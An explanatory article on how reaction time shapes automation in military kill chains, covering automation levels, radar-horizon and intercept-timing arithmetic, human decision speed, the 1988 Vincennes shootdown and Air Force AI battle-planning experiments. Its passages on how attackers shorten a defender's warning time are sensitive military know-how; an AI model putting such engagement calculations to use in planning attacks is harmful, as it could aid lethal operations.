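# How Reaction Time Determines the Degree of Automation in Military Kill Chains

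## Kill chains, levels of automation and what time pressure means

A kill chain is the sequence of steps a military force follows to carry out an attack or an interception, from first detecting a target to checking whether the weapon worked. It is called a chain because a failure at any step stops the whole process. People perform some steps and machines perform others. The division differs between weapon systems, and time is one of the main reasons. Staff planning a strike on a bridge can take days, but a ship's crew under missile attack may have a minute or two, and a step that takes a person twenty seconds uses up a good part of that.

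The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six steps in a kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. An engagement is one complete run through these steps against one target. A ship that detects an incoming missile goes through all six.

In the first step, *find*, the ship's radar picks up a small, fast object near the horizon that could be a missile, an aircraft or a false return. To *fix* it, the crew or its computers must identify the object and locate it precisely enough to shoot at it. In the Air Force's account, identification can include whether the object is friend, foe or neutral, what type of platform it is and, where anyone can tell, its intent. The evidence may come from eyesight, the object's electronic emissions, or its reply (or silence) when the ship sends an identification signal. The crew also estimates how long the object will remain open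 to attack. In the *track* step, the sensors follow the object continuously. If they lose it, the crew has to fix it again, and perhaps find it again first.

In the *target* step, someone decides which weapon the ship should use and checks whether the rules of engagement (the orders that lay down when a force may shoot) allow it, whether a friendly aircraft is in the way, and who has the authority to approve. The Air Force notes that this can be the longest of the six steps because it has the most requirements. In the *engage* step, the weapon receives the order and fires. In the *assess* step, the sensors look for the result. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine for all the US services, allows an immediate second attack after a confirmed miss, but the ship has that option only if the incoming missile is still far enough away.

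Military writers often describe the same sequence with an older and more general scheme, the observe, orient, decide and act (OODA) loop, which comes from the US Air Force officer John Boyd. To observe is to gather information, and to orient is to work out what it means. The cycle repeats because acting changes the situation, which someone must then observe again. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020) matches find and fix to observe, track to orient, target to decide, and engage and assess to act. It was a master's project at the Naval Postgraduate School that modelled the effect of automation on air defence.

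The match is loose. Fixing a target includes identifying it, which is already interpretation, and assessing a shot means observing again. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the steps differently, describing find, fix, track and assess as heavy in intelligence and surveillance work, and target and engage as heavy in labour, forces and decisions. Steps can also overlap or repeat, and a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can run the entire chain itself. A warship can do much the same, which saves the time that separate units spend passing messages.

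### Planned attacks, sudden targets and defence

US doctrine divides targeting into two categories, mainly by timing. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about early enough to include in a plan. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for that, or that change after the plan is issued. An earlier revision of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* replaced the terms "planned" and "immediate" with these names.

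Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ greatly in pace. Most of the staffs involved plan on cycles of roughly 72 to 96 hours, according to the U.S. Air Force, and the air staff usually handles five daily tasking orders (the documents that assign aircraft and weapons to targets) at once: one under assessment, one in execution and three at different stages of preparation. Dynamic targeting happens during the day's execution, and a staff may have to complete it in minutes. Both follow substantially the same steps. The Air Force warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with moving ones. Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and a building can become an urgent target if somebody discovers its use an hour before it matters.

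Acting quickly carries risks even when people make every decision. The Air Force warns that planners have less time to match the weapon to the target, so they may neglect fuse settings or the direction of attack, and that aircraft may fly with less jamming and other support to protect them. Commanders have to weigh these risks, along with the risk to civilians and to their own side, against the risk of acting too late.

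Defence against an attack already under way requires fast decisions, as dynamic targeting does, but the defender cannot postpone them. An air staff that runs out of time to strike a low-priority target can put it on a later day's order. When a missile is fired at a ship, the enemy has fixed the moment of impact, and the crew can respond only once the ship's sensors detect the threat. Failing to decide in time has the same result as deciding not to shoot. Shooting can also be a mistake, since the object on the radar may be a friendly aircraft or an airliner. The defender therefore has less opportunity than the attacker to take extra time to identify a target, although a mistake can be just as grave.

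### Ten levels and four functions

A step in the kill chain can be automated to different degrees. A computer that lists the available weapons and one that fires a weapon without human approval both help with the decision, and the dispute is about the difference between them. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual scale for grading that difference. Its ten levels build on an earlier scale by Sheridan and Verplank, and run from a person who does everything to a machine that acts without regard to the person. The right-hand column below applies each level to the ship's decision to fire.

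| Level | Division of work | On the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything | Officers work out the options and fire by hand |
| 2 | The machine offers all the options | The console lists every weapon that could reach the missile |
| 3 | The machine narrows them to a few | The console shows the best two or three |
| 4 | The machine suggests one | The console recommends one weapon; the crew fires it |
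| 5 | The machine carries out its suggestion if the person approves | An officer approves and the system fires |
| 6 | The machine gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The system fires at the end of a countdown unless an officer stops it |
| 7 | The machine acts, then always informs the person | The system fires and reports the shot |
| 8 | The machine acts, and informs the person only if asked | The system fires; officers must query it to learn why |
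| 9 | The machine acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | The system fires and may or may not report |
| 10 | The machine decides and acts without the person | The system fires, and the crew has no part in it |

Level 5 is called management by consent and level 6 management by exception. They differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If an officer is distracted, unsure or slow, the shot is held up at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. The veto window is the time a person has to stop an action that the machine has announced, and its length matters as much as its existence. A thirty-second window and a two-second window both count as level 6, but the first gives an officer time to look at the radar picture and ask a question, while the second leaves time for a reflex at most.

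From level 7 upward, nobody has to approve the shot, and the crew has no set time in which to stop it. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ in how much the crew learns afterwards, which matters a great deal for later engagements and for finding out what went wrong, but should make little difference to how fast the first shot leaves the ship. The scale therefore grades authority, and speed only indirectly. It is also of little use for determining who came up with the options. At level 5, the officer makes the final decision, but only on a single proposal that the machine has selected, and may never see the alternatives it rejected.

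Parasuraman and colleagues intended automation to be rated separately for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. Each can be anywhere from manual to fully automatic, independently of the others, so a whole system may have no single level. Suppose the ship's radar searches the sky and starts tracks without human help, which is a high level of automation for acquiring information. Its computer proposes an identity for each track and an operator confirms it, which is a middling level for analysis. The computer then recommends a weapon and the captain chooses, which puts deciding at level 4. Once the captain has given the order, the launcher loads, aims and fires by itself, so the action is also highly automated.

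The distinction matters in practice because automating an early function affects the later ones. Suppose a second ship has the same arrangement for weapons, but its computer assigns identities without confirmation. Its captain has as much authority over firing as the first captain. But if the computer has labelled an airliner as a missile, the second captain decides using a label that no person has checked, and may be unable to check it in the time available.

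The four functions correspond roughly to the four parts of Boyd's cycle, but they again fit the six steps of the kill chain imperfectly, because a single step can contain several functions. The fix step, for example, needs both new sensor data and a judgement about it. This is a reason to grade units smaller than steps. Jones and colleagues assigned levels of automation to seventeen separate decision points, and in one of their scenarios the levels ranged from 6 to 10 within a single engagement.

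### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses three phrases instead of the ten levels. A person is "in the loop" if the machine cannot act without that person, "on the loop" if the person supervises and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if the machine acts without a person's input or supervision. For the decision to fire, levels 1 to 5 put a person in the loop, level 6 on the loop, and levels 7 to 10 out of the loop.

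The phrases are handy, but they don't specify which function the person takes part in. Both captains above are in the loop for firing, though only the first ship has a person in the loop for identification. The phrases also put an officer who works out every option by hand in the same category as one who presses "approve" on a proposal that appeared three seconds earlier. "On the loop" sets no minimum length for the veto window, so it can describe either real supervision or a formality.

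Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop also depends on the period considered. If a ship's gun fires automatically at anything fast and inbound, the crew is out of the loop for each shot. But an officer switched the gun to automatic, chose the sector it covers, and can switch it off after the first burst. Over an hour, that officer is on the loop, and arguably in it. Two people can therefore describe the same gun in opposite terms without either being wrong about how it works. Stating the function, its level of automation and the length of any veto window avoids most of this confusion.

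### Stress as shortage of time

Jones and colleagues labelled their scenarios low, moderate and high "stress", and attached the labels to timelines of 58.65, 9.72 and 1.51 minutes. The word invites a misreading. It refers to how little time the threat allows, and they assigned it from data about threats, with no measurement of anybody's pulse or state of mind. "Time pressure" is the clearer term. It is a ratio:

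time pressure = time people would need ÷ time budget

The time budget is the time left for decisions after subtracting sensor and communication delays and the flight time of the defender's own weapon. Suppose a crew needs three minutes to complete its part of the chain. With a budget of six minutes, the ratio of time needed to time available is 0.5, and the crew has time to check its work. With a budget of ninety seconds, the ratio is 2, and the crew cannot finish in time. At a ratio of 1, the crew can just complete every step but has no time to check its work. Because the ratio depends on how long the crew needs as well as on the budget, the same missile puts a slow crew under more time pressure than a fast one.

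Time pressure is different from an operator's psychological strain. A shortage of time can cause strain, but so can danger, fatigue or the fear of killing the wrong people, which may affect even an operator who has an hour to decide. A well-drilled crew may stay calm through an engagement that it has no chance of completing by hand. Strain can also affect the ratio if it makes people slower or causes them to repeat a step.

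The central claim is that the shorter the time budget, the more steps a machine must perform. Jones and colleagues concluded from their simulations that high-stress air defence requires full automation, while low-stress air defence requires very little. "Must" here means only that the engagement will otherwise not finish in time. The machine may still misidentify the target.

A force can also save time without automation. The measures that the U.S. Air Force recommends for dynamic targeting are mostly organisational: doing steps in parallel, keeping armed aircraft on call, settling priorities and acceptable risks before any target appears, and giving the authority to engage to whichever command post has the best picture of the situation. These measures reduce the time people need, and a sensor that detects the missile earlier increases the time available. The claim is therefore strongest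 where a force has exhausted such measures and the ratio is still above 1. Even then, it may overstate how many steps have to be automated. If a single slow step, such as getting approval, takes up most of the crew's time, automating it could be enough.

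## How much time the defender or attacker has

The time budget for an interception starts with two distances: how far away the sensors detect the threat, and how far away the defender's own weapon has to hit it. Dividing the difference by the threat's speed gives the time between detection and interception. The interceptor's flight time and the delays then come off that. For a threat that flies straight at the defender at constant speed:

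time budget = (detection range − intercept range) ÷ threat speed − interceptor flight time − sensor and network delay

Intercepting a threat farther away leaves the defender less time to react, because the threat reaches the intercept point sooner and the interceptor takes longer to get there. But debris from a missile destroyed at very short range can still hit the defending ship, as Ousborne warned in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993), an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

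### The radar horizon

Against a missile that skims the sea, geometry usually sets the detection range. Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth's surface curves away beneath them, so a low missile stays out of sight until it comes over the horizon. The atmosphere bends the beam slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by calculating as if the Earth's radius were a third larger than it is. With heights in metres and the answer in kilometres:

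horizon distance ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height)

RF Essentials, a commercial engineering site, calculates a radar horizon of 31.8 km for an antenna at 30 m and a missile at 5 m. With the antenna at 20 m, the distance falls to about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one flying at 900 m/s covers it in 31 seconds.

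The time available to decide is shorter than these times to impact. If the crew wants to hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship, the interceptor averages 1,000 m/s, and radar and computers take five seconds to confirm a track, the crew has about 65 seconds to decide whether to fire at the slower missile and 15 seconds for the faster one. The faster missile has three times the speed but leaves less than a quarter of the time, because the interceptor's flight and the confirmation delay take ten seconds in both cases.

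Weather also changes the radar horizon. Temperature inversions can bend the beam further round the Earth, while other conditions bend it less than usual. With no bending, the 20 m antenna can detect the missile at 24 km, which is 80 seconds away at 300 m/s. If the bending is strong enough to double the Earth's effective radius, the antenna can detect it at 34 km, which gives the crew 113 seconds, about half a minute more.

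The horizon is only an upper limit on detection range. A radar may not pick out a small missile from the echoes of waves or a nearby coast until well after the missile has crossed the horizon. Ousborne considered this problem especially serious for ships operating close to land.

### Where 58.65, 9.72 and 1.51 minutes come from

Jones and colleagues took the ranges and speeds of eight Chinese, Russian and Iranian threats from open sources and paired each threat with nine American sensors. They measured the time to impact from the sensor's maximum detection range, or from the threat's own maximum range if that was shorter, and assumed that the threat flies in a straight line at constant speed.

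The low-stress deadline is the time the WZ-8, a fast Chinese drone, takes to cross the 4,828 km range of an early-warning radar. At 82.32 km per minute, that is 58.65 minutes. The high-stress deadline is based on the DF-17, a Chinese missile that releases a hypersonic glide vehicle (one that manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound), and the 310 km radar range of an Aegis warship. At 205.8 km per minute, covering that distance takes 1.51 minutes, or about 90 seconds.

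The moderate deadline of 9.72 minutes does not follow from the study's own table. It pairs the early-warning radar with the DF-21D, a Chinese ballistic missile listed at the same 205.8 km per minute with a range of 12,000 km. By the study's rule, the clock should start at the radar's limit of 4,828 km, which gives a deadline of about 23.5 minutes. The published figure fits a distance of 2,000 km. Most likely the timeline used 2,000 km and the range in the table has an extra digit. The error affects more than one cell, because the table also lists a flight time of 58.31 minutes, which must have been calculated from 12,000 km. The 9.72-minute figure is more believable because a range of 12,000 km would make the DF-21D an intercontinental missile, which it is not.

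The low-stress deadline of 58.65 minutes is a poor estimate of the warning this radar would give of this drone. A ground radar can detect a target thousands of kilometres away only if the target is far above the atmosphere, as a long-range ballistic warhead is for much of its flight. By the horizon formula, a drone at an altitude of 30 km comes into view at roughly 700 km, and at the speed in the study it arrives about nine minutes later. To get an hour's warning, the defender would need a sensor much closer to the drone, or above it. The 58.65 minutes can still represent an engagement with plenty of time.

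The 90-second deadline is too short because it assumes that the glide vehicle covers the last 310 km at the study's constant speed of 205.8 km per minute, or about Mach 10 (ten times the speed of sound). According to the National Academies' *A Threat to America's Global Vigilance, Reach, and Power* (2016), high-speed manoeuvring weapons will probably lose much of their speed on the way and strike at about Mach 3 to 4. If the glide vehicle slowed steadily from Mach 10 to Mach 4 over that distance, it would take nearly 130 seconds.

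### What the interceptor's flight takes away

Jones and colleagues list the speeds of American interceptors but do not subtract the interceptors' flight times from their three deadlines. Their figures are enough to do so. The Standard Missile 2, which warships fire at aircraft and missiles, flies at about 72 km per minute. The DF-17 reaches a point 50 km from the ship 76 seconds after detection, and the interceptor needs 42 seconds to get there, so the crew has to fire within 34 seconds of detection. The study also assumes about six seconds of delay in sensors, networks and launchers, which leaves the crew 28 seconds.

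The next table applies the same subtractions to all three deadlines. It covers only time, not whether a Standard Missile 2 could hit any of these targets.

| Scenario | Published deadline | Left for decisions, with an intercept at 50 km | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stress | 58.65 min | 57.25 min | 2% |
| Moderate stress | 9.72 min | 8.68 min | 11% |
| High stress | 1.51 min | 0.47 min (28 s) | 69% |

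The omission matters little when an hour is available, but it removes most of the available time in the 90-second case, which is the main basis of the argument for full automation. This does not weaken the argument, since people who cannot finish in 90 seconds cannot finish in 28 either. But machines also have less time, and a system that takes a minute would meet the published deadline and still fire too late.

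In the high-stress case, each extra kilometre of intercept range leaves the crew a little over a second less to decide. An intercept at 80 km leaves no decision time, so even a computer that decided instantly could not hit the threat farther out. If the captain accepts an intercept at 20 km, the crew has about 62 seconds to decide after delays, but much less time for a second shot if the first misses.

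### From half a second to half an hour

Some defenders have far less time than the crew of an Aegis ship. A rocket-propelled grenade that flies 150 m at 300 m/s reaches a vehicle in half a second. *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* (Feickert, 2016), a Congressional Research Service report, describes vehicle-mounted systems that automatically acquire, track and respond to incoming rockets and missiles. Military Machine, an enthusiast website, claims that the Israeli Trophy system does all this, including turning its launcher and firing, in under 100 milliseconds. The site is weak evidence for the exact figure, but the order of magnitude is believable because a system that took a full second would be too slow at that range.

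Soldiers on a base under mortar or rocket fire have somewhat longer. The U.S. Army's *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* describes troops in Iraq and Afghanistan as having just seconds to take cover. At Tarin Kot in Afghanistan, according to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2012), a radar gave 20 seconds or more of warning of rockets. It passed its data to C-RAM, a land version of a naval gun that shoots down shells and rockets within about 2,000 m. A soldier can use all 20 seconds to run to a shelter, but whoever controls the gun has less time. If the rocket flies at 400 m/s, it enters the gun's range five seconds before impact. The gun's bullets need about two seconds to reach it there, which leaves 13 seconds before the earliest useful shot.

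Jones and colleagues dropped two Army radars, with ranges of 20 km and 10 km, because the resulting times fell well below one minute. One of them is a counter-mortar radar that the study had paired with long-range missiles and drones, so dropping it was reasonable. But without these radars, the study's "high stress" deadline is longer than the shortest one air defenders face.

Long-range ballistic missiles give the defender more time. DIACC's *Hypersonic Aircraft*, an overview of the technology, says radars and satellites provide 20 to 30 minutes' warning of ballistic warheads. The warning is shorter with a single ground radar and a shorter flight. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Hypersonic Weapons Primer* (2019) quotes a RAND Corporation estimate that a radar on the surface of a smooth Earth would detect a warhead with a range of 3,000 km about 12 minutes before impact, and a glide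 vehicle about six minutes before. The horizon again explains the difference, since the warhead climbs high into space and the glider stays low. These times run from detection to impact, so the defender still has to subtract the interceptor's flight, which can take minutes at such distances.

An attacker can be short of time too, if the target is about to move. Ousborne pointed to cruise missiles on trucks and patrol boats, whose crews can "shoot and scoot", that is, fire and leave before anyone hits back. For the force hunting such a launcher, the formula becomes:

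time budget = time the target stays exposed − weapon flight time − sensor and network delay

Flight time often determines whether an attacker can hit a mobile target before it moves. Jones and colleagues give the Tomahawk cruise missile a speed of 14.67 km per minute, so one fired from a ship 300 km away takes about 20 minutes to arrive. A launcher that drives off after ten minutes escapes, however fast the attacker decides. An aircraft 30 km away, carrying a weapon of the same speed, needs two minutes, which leaves its crew and commanders nearly eight to decide, less any delay. A faster decision cannot help the ship, and the aircraft may already have enough time. Faster decisions matter most when flight and delay use up most, but not all, of the time the target is exposed.

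The attacker also has to guess when the time runs out. A ship's crew can calculate the moment of impact from the missile's track and correct the estimate as the missile approaches. But the launcher's crew decides when to drive away, and the attacker learns of the decision only when the launcher moves. If a commander plans for ten minutes and the launcher leaves after six, the commander loses the target even if the staff kept to its schedule.

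### Gaining time

Raising the antenna is the most direct way to see over the horizon, but the square root in the formula limits the gain. Raising it from 20 m to 40 m, which few ships could manage, adds less than 8 km. That gives the ship 25 more seconds against the 300 m/s missile and eight more against the 900 m/s one. For a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m, the horizon for the same sea-skimming missile is about 235 km away, which increases the times to impact from 92 and 31 seconds to 13 minutes and a little over four minutes. The aircraft's radar has to be sensitive enough to find a small missile at that distance, and the ship still needs a way to guide an interceptor towards a target that its own radar cannot detect.

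Placing a sensor forward also gives the defender more time. A second ship 50 km closer to the enemy, directly under the missile's path, adds as much as 167 seconds against the slower missile and 56 against the faster, minus the time its data take to arrive. Jones and colleagues assume in their model that this takes only a quarter of a second per message. Mark Walter, an executive at the defence contractor Amentum, argued on Federal News Network in 2026 that a delay of even a few seconds in tracking or sharing data can ruin a defence against hypersonic weapons. Walter's company has an interest in the subject, but simple arithmetic supports his point. Another five seconds of delay would use up 8 per cent of the available time if the defender had 65 seconds, and a third if it had 15.

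Satellites avoid the horizon problem by looking down. The South China Morning Post's *Are hypersonic missiles a game changer?* reports on a study which found that a hypersonic vehicle gliding through the atmosphere heats itself and the surrounding air so much that infrared sensors in space could see it for most of its flight. Defenders with such sensors might learn of an attack many minutes before a ship's radar picks it up. An infrared detection from orbit is enough to alert a crew and point its radars in the right direction, but firing an interceptor requires a track precise enough to guide it.

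Layered defence places several kinds of interceptor along the threat's path, so that a later one can deal with whatever an earlier one misses. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the US Missile Defense Agency and outside experts think a successful defence against hypersonic weapons has to begin before the last phase of flight, and that the agency was working on an interceptor for the glide phase. An outer layer gives the defender an extra chance to intercept, but the defender must make the first decision earlier, when it may know less about where the weapon is going.

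Leaving time for a second shot with the same weapon shortens the time for the first decision. In the example of the 20 m antenna, suppose the crew wants to fire once, take five seconds to see whether the shot worked, and fire again in time to hit at 5 km. The first intercept must then happen ten seconds before the last possible one. Against the 300 m/s missile, the first intercept must be at 8 km, which cuts the time for the first decision from 65 seconds to 52. Against the 900 m/s missile, it must be at 14 km, and the ship would have to fire about four seconds earlier than it can. Defenders usually fire two interceptors at once instead, which saves time but uses extra ammunition on targets that one interceptor might have destroyed.

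Faster interceptors help most when the intercept is far away. In the high-stress case, with the intercept at 50 km, doubling the interceptor's speed saves 21 seconds and raises the budget from 28 seconds to 49. In the sea-skimming example, with the intercept at 5 km, it saves 2.5 seconds. Ousborne thought that improving only detection, reaction time or interceptors would be inadequate. These calculations support his view, because the component that takes the most time differs between threats.

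### Losing time

Attackers try to shorten the time the defender has to react. A faster missile covers a given distance in less time, and flying lower reduces the distance at which the defender can detect it. A missile can also be shaped to return a weaker radar echo. Radar range varies with the fourth root of echo strength, so halving the range requires an echo one-sixteenth as strong. For a sea-skimming missile, a weaker echo doesn't help unless it makes the radar's range shorter than the distance to the horizon. Jamming can also delay detection. Attackers can time several missiles to arrive together, which is a problem of how many targets the defender can handle at once more than of distance.

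Manoeuvre also reduces the defender's time, because it makes a weapon's target harder to predict. A computer can project a ballistic warhead's path to the point of impact, so the defender knows early which city or ship is in danger. The defender cannot predict a hypersonic weapon's point of impact early on, and DIACC notes that this may compress the time for a decision. Sensors may track the weapon for minutes before it is clear which of several interceptor batteries it is heading for. The battery that has to fire can use only the time left after the weapon's course has ruled out the other targets.

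Late identification also shortens the time available to respond. Coastal areas are full of airliners and merchant ships, and Ousborne described how hard it is for crews and their systems to tell hostile tracks from neutral and friendly ones there. When a track first appears, there may not yet be enough evidence to identify it. An aircraft detected at 100 km and flying at 250 m/s is 400 seconds away. If it behaves like an airliner until it is 40 km away, then turns towards the ship and descends, the crew has only 160 seconds to recognise the attack and respond. A faster computer cannot recover the other 240 seconds, but a sensor that could tell the type of aircraft from further away might recover some of them, as might a radio call to the pilot if someone answers.

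## How long people and machines take

The time people need, which is the other half of the time-pressure ratio, varies widely with the task. Pressing a button when a light comes on takes a fifth of a second. Working out whether an approaching aircraft is hostile can take minutes, and planning an attack with weapons from several services can take a quarter of an hour. A single figure for human "reaction time" is therefore a poor guide to how much of a kill chain people can perform.

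### Noticing and choosing

The simplest laboratory task is to respond to a signal as soon as it appears. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults in New Zealand to press a mouse button whenever a bull's eye appeared on a screen. The mean time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after the researchers subtracted the delays of the monitor and the mouse. They also measured how long each person took to start a finger movement, and subtracted that from the reaction time to estimate that detecting the signal took about 131 milliseconds. Reaction time increased by only 0.55 milliseconds per year of age, so a 60-year-old would be about 22 milliseconds slower than a 20-year-old.

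These people knew that the next signal was at most two seconds away. A radar operator who has watched a quiet screen for four hours can't know when the next signal will come, and may react more slowly. *Differential Functional Changes in Visual Performance during Acute Exposure to Microgravity Analogue*, a medical paper on eyesight in simulated weightlessness, reports that average reaction times in earlier research ranged from 200 to 600 milliseconds, and suggests that distraction, fatigue and lapses of attention cause unusually long times.

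Choosing among several responses takes longer. In 1952 the British psychologist William Edmund Hick found that the time grows with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, a result now known as Hick's law. For n equally likely alternatives, a common form is:

reaction time ≈ a + b × log₂(n)

Here a is the time for a simple reaction, and b is the extra time for each doubling of the number of alternatives, typically around 150 milliseconds in laboratory tests. If a is 210 milliseconds, a person needs about 360 milliseconds to choose between two buttons, 510 for four and 660 for eight. Practice reduces b, as does placing each signal next to its button.

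These times matter only in the shortest engagements. If a rocket-propelled grenade reaches a vehicle in half a second, a soldier who must choose between two buttons has about 0.14 seconds for everything else. A ship's crew with 15 seconds to decide gains little from cutting the choices on a console from eight to two, which saves 0.3 seconds. Hick's law also assumes that the signal is unmistakable and the person already knows which button goes with it. But a missile warning may be false, and an officer choosing among eight weapons has to think about what each would do.

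### Identifying a contact and deciding to shoot

Evidence about an unknown aircraft arrives gradually and may conflict. The aircraft's speed and course may fit an attack while its height fits an airliner, and it may not answer the radio. Decision time depends on how soon the evidence becomes clear, so it can't be predicted from a constant like the one in Hick's law.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, about seven minutes after the airliner took off, killing all 290 people on board. According to the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first learning that the aircraft might be a threat.

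That is 220 seconds, compared with the 65 and 15 seconds calculated earlier for two sea-skimming missiles. It doesn't measure how long identification takes, because the captain was also fighting Iranian gunboats, could give the aircraft only part of his attention, and reached the wrong answer. More time might have helped, but only if someone had used it to question the reports that the aircraft was descending. The ship's own recorded data showed it climbing.

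The 220 seconds also include two decisions, identifying the aircraft and judging whether the situation warranted force. A correct identification would not have settled the second, because a military aircraft may be on patrol, lost, or testing the ship's reaction. Published timings seldom separate the two decisions, so it is hard to say how long the judgement about force takes on its own.

A force can do some of this thinking beforehand. Rules of engagement can specify the distance at which a crew should warn an aircraft and the behaviour that permits the crew to fire. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) recommends prepared routines of this general kind, rehearsed in realistic scenarios. Such routines save time when events match the rehearsal, but they save less and may mislead the crew when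 an airliner flies the way the attacker did in training.

### Trading accuracy for speed

People can also decide sooner by settling for less evidence. Neerincx and colleagues review models in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and the person decides. Under time pressure the threshold may drop, so the person decides earlier and is more likely to be wrong.

A simple version of such a model shows how sharply accuracy can fall when decisions are made faster. Suppose a contact is equally likely to be hostile or friendly, and weak evidence arrives at a steady rate. An operator who waits until the evidence favours one answer by 20 to 1 will be wrong about 5 per cent of the time. If the operator accepts odds of 4.5 to 1, the decision takes on average only about 35 per cent as long, but the error rate rises to 18 per cent. In a real engagement, the two possibilities are rarely equally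 likely, and the two errors have different consequences. A crew might reasonably demand stronger evidence before firing than before holding fire, until a suspected missile is so close that holding fire becomes the greater risk.

In the button-pressing experiment, Woods and colleagues also found that people with shorter reaction times made more false presses, probably because some of them guessed when the next signal would come. The correlation was modest, at −0.25.

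According to Neerincx and colleagues, time pressure also narrows attention to the most conspicuous cues, and stress makes people consider fewer alternatives and hold more firmly to their first choice. A ship's crew would easily notice a fast contact on a closing course, but it takes more effort to notice that the contact is also inside a civil air corridor or has not switched on a military radar. Their paper is a review and gives no timings, so it does not show when this narrowing would begin in a three-minute engagement.

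After the *Vincennes* disaster, the US Navy studied the problem in a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which ran through the 1990s. *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (1996), a study from the programme by Kaempf, Klein and colleagues, drew on interviews with officers from Aegis ships about past air defence incidents. The officers had spent most of their effort on understanding the situation. They usually recognised it from a few features and took the usual action for it, seldom comparing several actions. When the evidence did not match a familiar pattern, they tried to build a story that would explain it.

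This way of deciding is fast, and it often works well for experienced officers because the first option they think of tends to be workable. It fails when the first plausible match is wrong and the officer interprets later evidence to fit it. The Navy's researchers therefore designed a prototype display that listed the evidence for and against a contact being hostile, so that officers would see evidence against their first judgment without having to search for it. Officers may remember their reasoning in interviews as tidier than it was, but the pattern agrees with the laboratory findings that Neerincx and colleagues review.

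### The DASH experiments

People take longer to plan an attack than to react to one. In 2025 the US Air Force compared people with software at this planning in three experiments in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The participants were battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from a control centre. In each experiment, programmers from several companies and the Air Force had about two weeks to build tools for one part of that job, and battle managers tested them in simulated combat.

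The first experiment, in April, was about deciding which actions towards something on the battlefield, such as striking, rescuing or resupplying it, are possible, permissible and desirable. In an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) describes how American and Canadian battle managers first used only their existing tools, then worked through a similar but not identical scenario with the new software. Average decision time fell sevenfold, the software generated three times as many valid solutions, and its errors were "on par with human error". Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* notes that officials took these results from an "initial analysis". Because the unaided run came first, practice may account for part of the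 gain, and the second scenario may also have been easier.

DASH-2, held in July, was an experiment in choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. Six company teams and one military team took part. The final comparison measured the speed, quantity and quality of people's work with and without the software. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiments, said that the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds.

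The software was 120 times faster in elapsed time and 400 times faster in plans per second, the figure Breaking Defense calculated. But Col. John Ohlund, who directed the team, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that the recommendations came 16 times faster. One participant told the same outlet that the unaided process took about ten minutes. If the software were 16 times faster than a process lasting either 10 or 16 minutes, it would take more than half a minute rather than eight seconds, so Ohlund may have averaged over several tools or problems. The Air Force has not explained the difference.

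The official account also describes the software's accuracy more favourably than the general does. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software was as accurate as people, and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Claude said that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather. He thought later versions would account for such factors, but expected that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

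Both statements can be true, because the staff working by hand may have made just as many mistakes. Even if the error rates were equal, officers who spent 16 minutes building a plan know why they chose each weapon, while an officer who receives ten finished plans has to find the faulty ones. If 70 per cent are valid, about three of the ten are not. Breaking Defense noted that subtle errors are harder to catch than blatant ones.

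The number of solutions makes them harder to check. According to the Department of War, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No one could read that many, so the battle managers had to rely on the software's ranking. The accuracy of the top few options therefore matters much more than the average accuracy of all 300, but the Air Force published no separate figure for the top options.

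DASH-3 took place in September with American, Canadian and British operators, again with six company teams and one military team. The task was to produce whole courses of action, such as a long-range attack that also needed refuelling aircraft and jamming. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reported that the software produced recommendations up to 90 per cent faster than traditional methods and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People working by hand typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

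Ohlund gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had about 20 pages of unfamiliar material to read beforehand and worked with unclassified approximations of their usual data. The 97 per cent figure came from one tool, whose developers had reworked all the spreadsheets and text in that material into a form their software could use. The speed comparison does not include the time this took.

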